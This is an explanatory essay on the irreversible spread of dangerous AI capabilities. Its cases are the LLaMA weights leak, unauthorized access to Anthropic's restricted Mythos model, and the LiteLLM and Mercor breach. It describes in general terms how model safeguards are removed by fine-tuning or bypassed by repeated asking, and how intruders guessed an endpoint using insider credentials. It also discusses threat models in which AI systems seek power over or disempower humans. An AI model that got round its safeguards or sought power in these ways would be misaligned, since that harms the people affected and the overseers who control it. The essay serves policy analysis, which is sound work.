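# Irreversible Spread of Dangerous AI Capabilities After a Small Incident

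## How a small AI failure can have permanent effects

The irreversible spread of dangerous AI capabilities is a concern in AI safety and governance about failures that do little direct harm but cannot be undone. Typical examples are a developer losing control of the file that contains one of its models, or a researcher publishing a technique that others can use to cause harm. Such an event is a bounded incident, meaning that its direct harm is limited and brief, regardless of its later effects. It may lead to proliferation, the spread of a capability to more actors through copying, theft, publication or independent rediscovery.

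Writers on AI risk usually reserve the word "unrecoverable" for catastrophes after which humanity cannot regain its former prospects, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems. A leaked model is not such a catastrophe on the day it leaks, but it might belong in the same class because it takes away the power to withdraw a dangerous capability, which people may need later. Some hold that every such release is a permanent loss. Others reply that a release only makes the capability available sooner, since rivals would soon have built the same thing. A third view is that information alone is not a capability, because using it takes equipment, money and skill.

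### What spreads, and how

A language model like those behind ChatGPT is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its tasks well. A comparatively short program then uses them to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and can also alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples they choose.

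Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who steals the weights doesn't need the data, engineers or months of computation used to produce them. According to RAND, the thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how the weights are arranged), which the thief might work out from the weights themselves.

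Developers offer models as either closed or open-weight. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can therefore keep records, refuse requests, suspend accounts or switch the model off. An open-weight model can be downloaded, run and modified by anyone. People often call such models "open source", though Meta's Llama 3, for instance, was released without its training data. RAND notes that once a model is public, guarding any particular copy has no further value.

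Capabilities spread through three channels. One is the model's weights, which a thief can steal, an insider can leak or the developer can publish. A developer that publishes weights has considered the decision beforehand, but it loses control of them as completely as it would in a leak. The largest models' weights take up terabytes, which RAND considers an advantage for defenders because a transfer of that size is easier to notice.

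Published techniques are far smaller and harder to guard. A method for training a model, bypassing its safeguards or using it for a particular attack fits in a paper or a few pages of instructions. RAND makes the same point about a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize and take elsewhere.

Finally, many actors can learn to reproduce a capability without taking anything from the developer who had it first. They may do their own research, or they may use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the same abilities. This kind of spread involves no single event to prevent and no object to recall. However, it is the slowest and most expensive channel, because it requires data, hardware and expertise that a thief does not need.

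The first two channels can work very fast. *AI governance challenges part 3*, an article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives the example of StyleGAN, a realistic image generator that the chip company Nvidia made public in 2019. Within days, its invented human faces had spread widely across the internet, and fake social media accounts using such faces appeared later that year.

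### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced its LLaMA family of language models in February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta sent them to those it approved rather than posting them on the open internet. CyberScoop reported that Meta judged the applications case by case. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, the package contained models of four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights.

The arrangement lasted a week. On 3 March somebody posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). The link was a torrent, which shares a file by having everyone who downloads it pass pieces on to others, so no central server is needed. One user proposed on Meta's own page on the code-sharing site GitHub that the company add the torrent to its instructions.

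Meta sent copyright notices to sites such as GitHub, which removed some of the links and download tools. The notices could not remove copies already on private computers, and a torrent keeps working as long as a few users stay online. A year later, RAND wrote that there had been at least one known case, and arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly. It cited LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive had confirmed the leak in January 2024.

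Within weeks, in March 2023, researchers at Stanford University showed what people could build on LLaMA. They trained it further on text that OpenAI's models had written, a simple case of distillation, and named the result Alpaca. The work cost under $600. They then took their Alpaca demonstration offline over safety concerns, but CFG points out that the instructions for recreating the model are still on GitHub. Anyone with those instructions, the leaked weights and a few hundred dollars could make it again.

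At the time, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect a flood of personalised spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), while others quoted by The Verge thought wider access would make AI safer. CFG, writing after Llama 3 came out, still knew of no major incident from the spread of advanced models.

LLaMA is weak by 2026 standards, and anyone who wants an open-weight model can download a far better one. The leaked files still circulate, but hardly anyone has a reason to want them. The leak is good evidence of how quickly a developer can lose control of a model's weights, but we can't learn much from it about what happens when the lost model is dangerous.

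### The Mythos incident

Three years later, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also tried to restrict a model to a selected group and also failed within days. The consequences were quite different because nobody outside had the model file.

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. In testing, it had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and written working attacks on them, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model on launch* (2026). Anthropic therefore held it back from general release. A dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and around 40 other organisations could use it to repair software before attackers had anything similar.

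That same day, a handful of people from a private Discord group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later, citing an anonymous source who provided screenshots and a live demonstration. The group had guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses, and it had help from inside the supply chain. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a member who worked for a contractor used credentials from that job, while heise online's *Anthropic's dangerous AI Mythos* reports that someone posed as a service provider's employee. The accounts agree that the group tried the model on harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond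 one outside vendor's systems.

None of these reports describes anyone copying the weights. Meta had given its approved researchers the weights as a file, but Anthropic gave its partners a connection to the model, which the intruders found a way to share. Every request they made still had to go to a machine that held the model, so Anthropic or its vendor could cut off their access by cancelling the credentials, changing the address or shutting the model down.

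In June 2026, Anthropic showed how quickly a developer can withdraw a model. The US government ordered it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company decided that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that repeatedly sent requests to the model, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 that evening (Willison, 2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the newest model, so much of the delay came from the decision to withdraw the models rather than the work of disabling them. The withdrawal was also reversible,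 and Anthropic said at once that it hoped to restore access.

Hosted access has weaknesses of its own. Some of the roughly 200 organisations with the older Mythos Preview kept it after the June shutdown, as The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported. More seriously, a company can only cut off users it knows about, so revocation works in practice only while somebody is monitoring access. The Discord group had been using Mythos for two weeks when Bloomberg published, apparently without Anthropic noticing. David Lindner, head of information security at the firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. Lindner was inferring this from how easy the break-in was, and offered no evidence of an actual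 Chinese intrusion.

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the group also based its guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor. Mercor is a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, traced the Mercor breach to malicious code that a hacking group known as TeamPCP had planted in LiteLLM. Developers use this free software library to connect their programs to AI services, and typically download it millions of times a day. The code was designed to collect passwords and other credentials. It was removed within hours of its discovery, but by then it had affected thousands of companies, including Mercor. An extortion gang, Lapsus$, later claimed to hold as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data.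 This data included 939 gigabytes of source code, according to court filings and hackers' claims summarised by The Next Web (2026).

The LiteLLM compromise was small and brief by the usual measures, but the stolen data stayed in circulation. Within weeks, some of it helped strangers find a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. It is hard to tell how much the data helped, and it was probably one factor among several. The contractor's access may have mattered more, and The Next Web's account of the Mythos incident attributes the guess about the model's location to familiarity with Anthropic's addresses, without mentioning Mercor.

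### Copies, use and harm

When people call a leak irreversible, they may mean that the copies will always exist, that people will always be able to use them, or that the harm cannot be repaired. These claims are independent, and in many arguments about AI releases, people prove one and wrongly conclude another.

The permanence of copies is the easiest to establish. Once weights are on computers that the developer does not control, nobody can show that every copy has been deleted, because people can store the files offline and pass them on. CFG considers tracing them practically impossible. This is true from the first day, whether the model is weak or dangerous.

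How useful the copies remain depends on what changes around them. The stolen Mercor data showed how Anthropic forms its web addresses, which is useful only until Anthropic changes the scheme, however many copies survive. Stolen passwords become useless in the same way, because the owner still controls what they unlock. Model weights are different because they contain the capability itself, so the owner can't disable the copies by changing something else. Weights can still become less useful over time. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in today's software will have fewer to find once people have repaired them. Weights can also become more useful as hardware gets cheaper and people publish better methods for fine-tuning models or removing their safeguards.

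Some harms can be repaired, as when a bank refunds stolen money, but deaths are permanent. Irreparable harm can occur even if nobody keeps a copy of the model. In principle, a person with one evening's access to a closed model could get help with an attack whose effects last for decades. Revoking access prevents further requests but does not remove what the user has already learned or saved, including outputs that could be used for distillation.

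Copies of LLaMA are permanent, but the model is now almost useless, and no lasting harm is known. The model in the Mythos incident was vastly more capable, but as far as the reports show, the incident had no permanent effects of any of these kinds. A model's capability therefore doesn't determine whether its release is permanent, and the worrying case is the permanent release of a highly capable model.

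### Whether a leak allows a second attempt

The best-known argument about irreversible failure in AI safety concerns the "first critical try". The argument is that with sufficiently powerful AI, people will have to get some attempt right, because failure would leave nobody able to try again.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the "critical try" that matters is the first point at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, safety depends on the systems' choices rather than on limits to their abilities. That power might belong to one system, to several that coordinate, or to many that seek power separately over a shorter or longer period. Failures before that point leave people alive to learn from them. Carlsmith notes that a critical try need not be worrying. Drinking from a bottle of water is one with respect to whether the water is poisoned,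 but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. He adds that humans sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising where the stakes are lower.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing advocate of halting the development of superintelligence, is much less hopeful about learning from practice. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) begins with the Viking 1 lander on Mars, whose software engineers could repair by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the ageing battery, but it overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so no later correction could get through. Yudkowsky writes, "The error had destroyed the intended mechanism for recovering from errors." Yudkowsky argues that superintelligence is in the same position, because people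 can only experiment safely on systems too weak to kill them, and must then rely on those lessons with a system that is strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from the weaker systems, but denies that they will have learned enough.

A leak of weights is not by itself a failed critical try on either version, because everybody survives it and the developer can guard the next model better. But the developer cannot correct a leak like an ordinary error. When a hosted model misbehaves, its developer can learn from the mistake and also repair it. After a leak, the developer can apply what it learns only to models that have not leaked. As with Viking, it has lost the channel it used to send corrections to the one that has.

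Viking was only one probe, and Yudkowsky allows for this difference of scale. The loss of another spacecraft, Mars Observer, in the 1990s was final for the managers who had staked their careers on it, but not for humanity. The leak of a model as strong as LLaMA is likewise not final for humanity. Unlike lost spacecraft, however, leaks accumulate, because each leaked model remains available and, as with Mercor, one leak can make the next incident easier. In Carlsmith's slowest scenario, many AI systems seek power separately over a long period, and people have time to notice and correct each case. A model that nobody can switch off makes this correction harder. How much harder depends on what the model can do, whether defences catch up while the copies are still dangerous, and how soon somebody else would have built the same thing.

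## The case that an irreversible release is a permanent loss

People who regard a dangerous release as a permanent loss accept that some leaks, like LLaMA's, do little harm. Their argument concerns models that could help someone cause a catastrophe. For these models, they place the loss on the day the weights become public, even if nobody misuses them for years, because from then on nobody can prevent misuse by withdrawing the model. The argument has five premises:

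1. Once weights are public, nobody can recall every copy.
2. Anyone who holds a copy can remove the model's safeguards.
3. The number of holders only grows.
4. Some holders will be malicious or careless.
5. A single success by one of them could be catastrophic.

If all five are true, a release creates a risk that no later decision by the developer can remove. People can still protect themselves, for instance by repairing software or developing vaccines, but these measures take longer than switching off a model and may not work.

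### Who holds the premises, and on what evidence

The least disputed part of the case is that released weights can't be recalled. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts and on advisers from over 30 countries, treats the release of weights as irreversible. Sharing sites can stop many casual wrongdoers by taking the weights down, but this doesn't remove copies that people have already saved, as with LLaMA. The developer also can't make users install a corrected version, so a flaw can persist in every product built on the original.

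People who run a model on their own computer can easily remove its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, which the user can leave out. Others come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, which further training can undo. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment that removed the safety training from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 worth of computing. Llama 2 dates from 2023, but newer models have not done much better. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests how well models can hack, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again a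 few times.

AISI concludes that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because the developer can no longer monitor the model's use or withdraw it. AISI limits this conclusion to dangerous models and doesn't claim that a single misuse would be catastrophic.

The number of holders can fall as well as grow, since people delete files, and many of those who downloaded LLaMA have presumably done so. But the loss is still permanent if anyone who wants a copy later can find one, and they can. Released models also spread in altered forms. Toh and Jain describe how users retrain a model, merge it with others, compress it for cheaper hardware or connect it to tools, and then upload the result for others to alter again. Public collections now hold millions of models, many of them descended from a fairly small number of releases.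 The original developer's safety tests provide little evidence about these descendants, and nobody has to test them before using them.

With so many potential users, some will almost certainly be malicious or careless. Bengio and colleagues point out that many users have neither the skill nor any reason to remove safeguards, so the concern is a highly motivated minority. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that defenders have to guard every route because an attacker needs only one attempt to work.

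The main dispute is over the fifth premise, that one success could be catastrophic. The other four were true, or nearly true, of LLaMA, and no known disaster followed. Without the fifth, they show only that a release is permanent.

One common way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up over successive releases. For example, if ten releases each raise the risk by 10% over the level before, the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high, even though each step looked acceptable. Withdrawing the models cannot bring the risk back down to its earlier level, and each release raises the baseline for judging the next one.

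### The nonproliferation proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) accepts the whole argument for the most dangerous models. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They want governments to treat advanced AI as they treat nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorist groups and small pariah states.

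They would allow open release of a technology that helps defenders more than attackers. They would restrict one that favours attackers and could do large-scale harm, and they consider the case debatable if the harm would stay local. They place engineered diseases and attacks on infrastructure among the large-scale dangers, because cures take longer to develop than pathogens, and operators of power and water systems often leave old software unpatched for years.

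The first of the proposal's three parts is compute security, which means knowing where advanced AI chips are and preventing smuggling. Sellers would need a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. Manufacturers could also program chips to determine their location from signal delays, and to shut down in an unauthorised country or when their permission expired.

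Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that information security could keep model weights, and the research ideas behind them, from a rival superpower. Trying would take years and drive away many of the foreign researchers American AI companies depend on. They aim instead to stop well-funded terrorists, and insiders who might publish weights because they believe everyone should have them. They argue that publishing a model that can help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing it to a rival state, because terrorists are much more likely to make biological weapons. Once published, such a model would be "irreversibly proliferated", a phrase they also use for a published bioweapon recipe. They therefore suggest an international agreement not to release the weights of any model with the abilities of an expert virologist.

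The remaining part, AI security, covers models that the public can use. It includes training models to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and checking the identity of people who need sensitive help. A virologist with a legitimate project could get fuller access, and the company could cut off anyone who abused that access.

These measures are meant to back each other up, but publishing the weights defeats two of them at once, because the information is then public and identity checks and filters only work while the developer runs the model. Controlling chips would still limit how many copies someone could run, but it would be a weak defence against a small group that needed only a few, since running a model costs far less than training it. This is why the proposal's firmest prohibition applies before release.

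### Information hazards and the vulnerable world

The argument predates today's language models. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea alone, because a capable person can work out the details. Demonstrating that something is possible can also encourage others to try it. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many known facts are the most dangerous, saving an attacker the search.

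Model weights are most like a data hazard, since a person can use them without understanding how they work, while a published technique is often closer to an idea hazard. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it released neither weights nor methods, but its rivals still learned how good a model could be at finding software flaws. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

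Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom argues that people cannot put a black ball back, because "we can invent but we cannot un-invent."

Bostrom's main illustration is a world with "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling some of them why, which would have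 spread the secret. Banning the research would have led excluded physicists to guess at the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the method independently. Eventually some people would have used the method, and governments would have had to try to confiscate glass and batteries.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world develops far stronger policing and global governance. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. Humanity might recover from either, so devastation is not necessarily permanent. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

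Bostrom makes the premises about malicious holders and single successes more precise. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Threats of punishment won't stop them, and halving their number might reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance how many such people a new technology would need in order to cause devastation. If one person is enough, the remaining half could still cause it.

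How hard a weapon is to make also matters, but less when each success does more damage. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years if the same team could instead make a disease that killed billions. Leaking a model that makes the bomb possible is therefore a much smaller loss than leaking one that makes the disease possible, although the copies are equally permanent.

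The danger from a release can end even if the copies are permanent. In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability ends when people can afford adequate protection, and the world is permanently vulnerable only if no protection is possible and the technology is never lost. Delay can therefore be useful even if every dangerous technology will eventually be developed, because it gives people time to develop protective technologies first.

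### The value of waiting

Economists developed a more precise argument for delay by studying forests and undeveloped land. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Claude Henry (1974) considered whether to destroy public forests to build a ring road around Paris. He showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. This is called the irreversibility effect. When a step cannot be undone and more will soon be known, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

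Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a similar result the same year. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates it as a choice over two periods. If the owner of a piece of land develops it now, it stays developed in both periods. An owner who preserves it can decide again in the second period, after learning what each choice is worth. If D is the later benefit of development and P is the later benefit of preservation, the owner who waits can expect E[max(D, P)], the average of whichever turns out better. An owner who had to choose without learning anything could expect only max(E[D], E[P]), the better of the two averages. The first amount is never smaller than the second, and the difference is the option value.

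The same reasoning applies to a model's weights. Suppose that releasing a model gives the world benefits worth 10 per period, but there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and also does damage worth 200 per period. Suppose too that the developer will know whether it is dangerous by the start of the second period. The average damage is 20 per period, so a release loses 10 per period on average.

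| Choice | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights now | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Wait, and release only if the model is safe | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, but a rival releases an equivalent in period 2 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Host the model now, and withdraw it if it is dangerous | −10 | 9 | −1 |

Waiting is worth 9 because the model has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing its benefit of 10 in the second period. This is 29 more than releasing now is worth. By Fisher's formula, only 9 of the 29 is option value, and the developer could get the other 20 by never releasing the model.

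The irreversibility effect is easier to see when a release looks worthwhile. If the chance of danger is 4%, the average damage is 8 per period, and an immediate release gains an average of 2 per period, or 4 in total. The developer should still wait, because waiting is worth 9.6. With these benefits and damages, an immediate release has a positive average gain whenever the chance of danger is below 5%, but is better than waiting only when the chance is below about 2.6%.

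Most of the loss in this example comes from irreversibility. A developer that offers the same model through its own service takes the same risk in the first period, but it can withdraw the model if it proves dangerous, as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours. With a 10% chance of danger, hosting reduces the average loss from 20 to 1. This assumes that hosting is as useful as open weights and that the damage stops when access does. The second assumption would be false if users had already learned how to make a weapon.

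If a rival will release an equivalent model in the second period anyway, waiting avoids only the first period's loss, and its advantage shrinks from 29 to 10. Waiting no longer has option value, because the developer can't use what it learns to keep the model out of circulation. With a 4% chance of danger, waiting would now be a mistake, since it would be worth 2 and immediate release would be worth 4. A developer that expects a rival to follow shortly should therefore wait only if the release would, on average, do more harm than good.

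Bostrom describes a similar problem for the Manhattan Project. Suppose its leaders had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years of study to find out whether it would. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead because they feared Germany would not wait.

Waiting has option value only if the developer can also learn something in the meantime. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists this as a condition along with uncertainty and irreversibility. AI developers can learn by testing a model, giving outside auditors access, or releasing it to progressively larger groups. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the example with a 10% chance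 of danger, suppose that the tests detect only half of all dangerous models. A model that passed would still have a 5.3% chance of being dangerous, and releasing it would lose money on average. The tests would have to detect about 53% of dangerous models for waiting to have any option value. With worse tests, the developer's best choice is never to release the model.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. The simple two-period model is still a reasonable guide to publishing weights, which is close to an all-or-nothing choice.

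### The lasting costs of withholding

Critics object that withholding a model can also have permanent effects. If only a few companies or governments have the most capable models, they may gain power that others can't take back. Zhang counts decentralised power among the benefits of open weights, and Bengio and colleagues warn that without open weights, poorer communities could be shut out of AI's benefits. Irreversibility also benefits people who depend on a model. AISI notes that an open-weight model gives them a base that its provider cannot change or discontinue. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the company disabled them.

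Secrecy can also protect the people who keep the secrets. Bostrom observes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and cites Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that access to secrets gives insiders status and power. Kantrowitz thought openness produced better results, at least in peacetime, even for a country's military strength.

Hendrycks and colleagues report that opponents of chip controls fear the controls would concentrate power and enable a single world government. They reject the hands-off policy these opponents favour, but they also warn that a state with a monopoly on the strongest AI might use surveillance to make a totalitarian regime unshakable. Their plan tries to avoid this by leaving several major powers with capable AI and restricting only terrorists and pariah states.

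Bostrom's remedy for a vulnerable world would concentrate far more power. In one version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send recordings to AI for analysis. Bostrom acknowledges very serious potential downsides to such policing but says almost nothing about them. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to things like easy nukes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. If Hanson is right, governments could create a permanent system of control to prevent a danger that would not have occurred anyway.

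Withholding a model's weights also harms defenders, because it keeps the model from many people who would use it to find and repair flaws in software. Hosted access reduces this harm. The organisations with early access to Mythos Preview could repair software during what Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer, the time before a new capability becomes widely available. But a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a free program is unlikely to get early access, and may face attackers with an equivalent model before having one to defend with.

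In the two-period example, with a 10% chance of danger and no rival, a one-period delay would have to do lasting harm worth more than 29, nearly three periods' benefits, for immediate release to be the better choice. That threshold falls to 10 if a rival is about to release, and to 5.6 if there is no rival but the chance of danger is only 4%. The objection is therefore strong for models that are probably harmless but weak for those that might well help someone start a pandemic. A developer that waits can usually still release the model later, unless whoever gained power during the delay prevents it.

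## The case that a release only brings forward what was coming

In the two-period example, waiting lost its option value once a rival was about to release an equivalent model. On the second view of dangerous releases, nearly every developer is in that position, because the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls steeply after somebody first reaches it. The copies of a leaked model are permanent, but the leak makes little difference after a year or two, because by then somebody else would have released an equivalent whose copies would also be permanent.

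### Why old capabilities get cheap

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the fall in cost to two improvements. Chips get cheaper, so a given sum buys more computation, and training methods get better, so a given amount of computation produces a more capable model. A developer that keeps spending the same amount therefore gets a better model each year (the performance effect), while one that only wants a model as good as last year's can have it for less (the access effect). Training a program to 93% accuracy on a standard image recognition test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. The biggest spenders benefit too, so they can stay ahead even as everyone else acquires capabilities that only they used to have.

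Chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Methods and training data seem to improve much faster, but estimates vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single scale of capability and estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the institute that Yudkowsky helped to found, considers only the models that reached each level with the least computation and estimates a fall of 16 to 60 times a year.

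If the computation to train a model costs $100 million today, and methods improve tenfold a year and chips by 49%, training an equivalent model will cost about $30,000 in three years. If methods improve only twofold a year, it will cost $3.8 million, which a well-funded criminal group could still afford. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the cost of running a model also falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $250,000 of computing in six years.

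These figures may exaggerate how easily a newcomer could catch up. Epoch AI attributes much of the improvement to better data, including text written by stronger models. In one early case of distillation, the smaller model kept 97% of the original's abilities with 3% of the computation. A follower that relies on distillation needs access to the leader's outputs, so the leader may be able to slow it by restricting that access. But some studies that exclude distilled models still find very rapid progress. Some improvements also help large developers more than small ones. In one comparison, a modern design needed about 6 times less computation than an older one in a tiny training run, but 26 times less in a run thirty times larger.

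### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that this pattern makes some policies much harder than others. A government with a frontier target focuses on the most advanced systems at any given time, perhaps to learn how close companies are to human-level AI, and can concentrate on the few organisations with the largest computing clusters. A government with a fixed-capability target wants to stop a particular ability from spreading, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid or make smallpox in a garage. It has to watch more people every year, because more of them can afford to build or run a model with that ability.

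Toner thinks that export controls on chips could limit how many countries and companies build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but could not stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI is closer to this imaginary case than to real nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that export controls only give a country some time before its competitors catch up, and that what matters is how the country uses that time.

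If this is right, a leak only makes wide access come sooner. Suppose a leaked model gives everyone a capability 18 months before somebody would have released an equivalent. The leak is responsible for the extra attacks during those 18 months, but only for those later attacks that would have failed if defenders had had the extra time to prepare. And if one of the early attacks caused an unrecoverable catastrophe, it would hardly matter that the leak had only brought access forward by 18 months.

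### Adaptation buffers and resilience

Toner argues that during an adaptation buffer, only a few frontier developers have the new capability, and everyone else can find out what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. Governments could help operators of power and water systems improve their security, or pay for new defensive software built with the best models. To prepare for biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner offers these ideas as sketches, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

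Toner describes two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay wide access a little by keeping the most advanced models private for some months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. Researchers can predict dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. For example, some AI companies run uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at parts of a dangerous task with a model than without it. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens.

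Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, emphasize preparation even more. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call the theft of a model's weights a shock, meaning an event that may or may not lead to harm, and argue that a society relying on nonproliferation is badly prepared for shocks. They developed the argument in a 2026 essay for the same institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies can release.

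They argue that controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and its main techniques are public. By their estimate, open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. A regime that relied only on developers' control over access would erode constantly, and one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it. To keep it working, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even access to hosted ones, and might end up deciding what AI research people could publish. It would then face the same demands with the next powerful digital technology.

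Kapoor and Narayanan cite the US government's earlier attempt to control encryption software, which included export restrictions and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This is good evidence that such controls can be serious mistakes. But encryption mainly protects people, so it is weaker evidence about a technology that mainly helps attackers.

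They recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that repairs its software promptly is safer from attackers whether they use a leaked model, a model they trained from scratch, or no AI at all. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from resilience. Some governments already seem doubtful that they can restrict access to hacking models. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a call to action on AI and hacking. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) interprets the agencies as believing that nobody can limit powerful offensive capabilities to benign users any longer.

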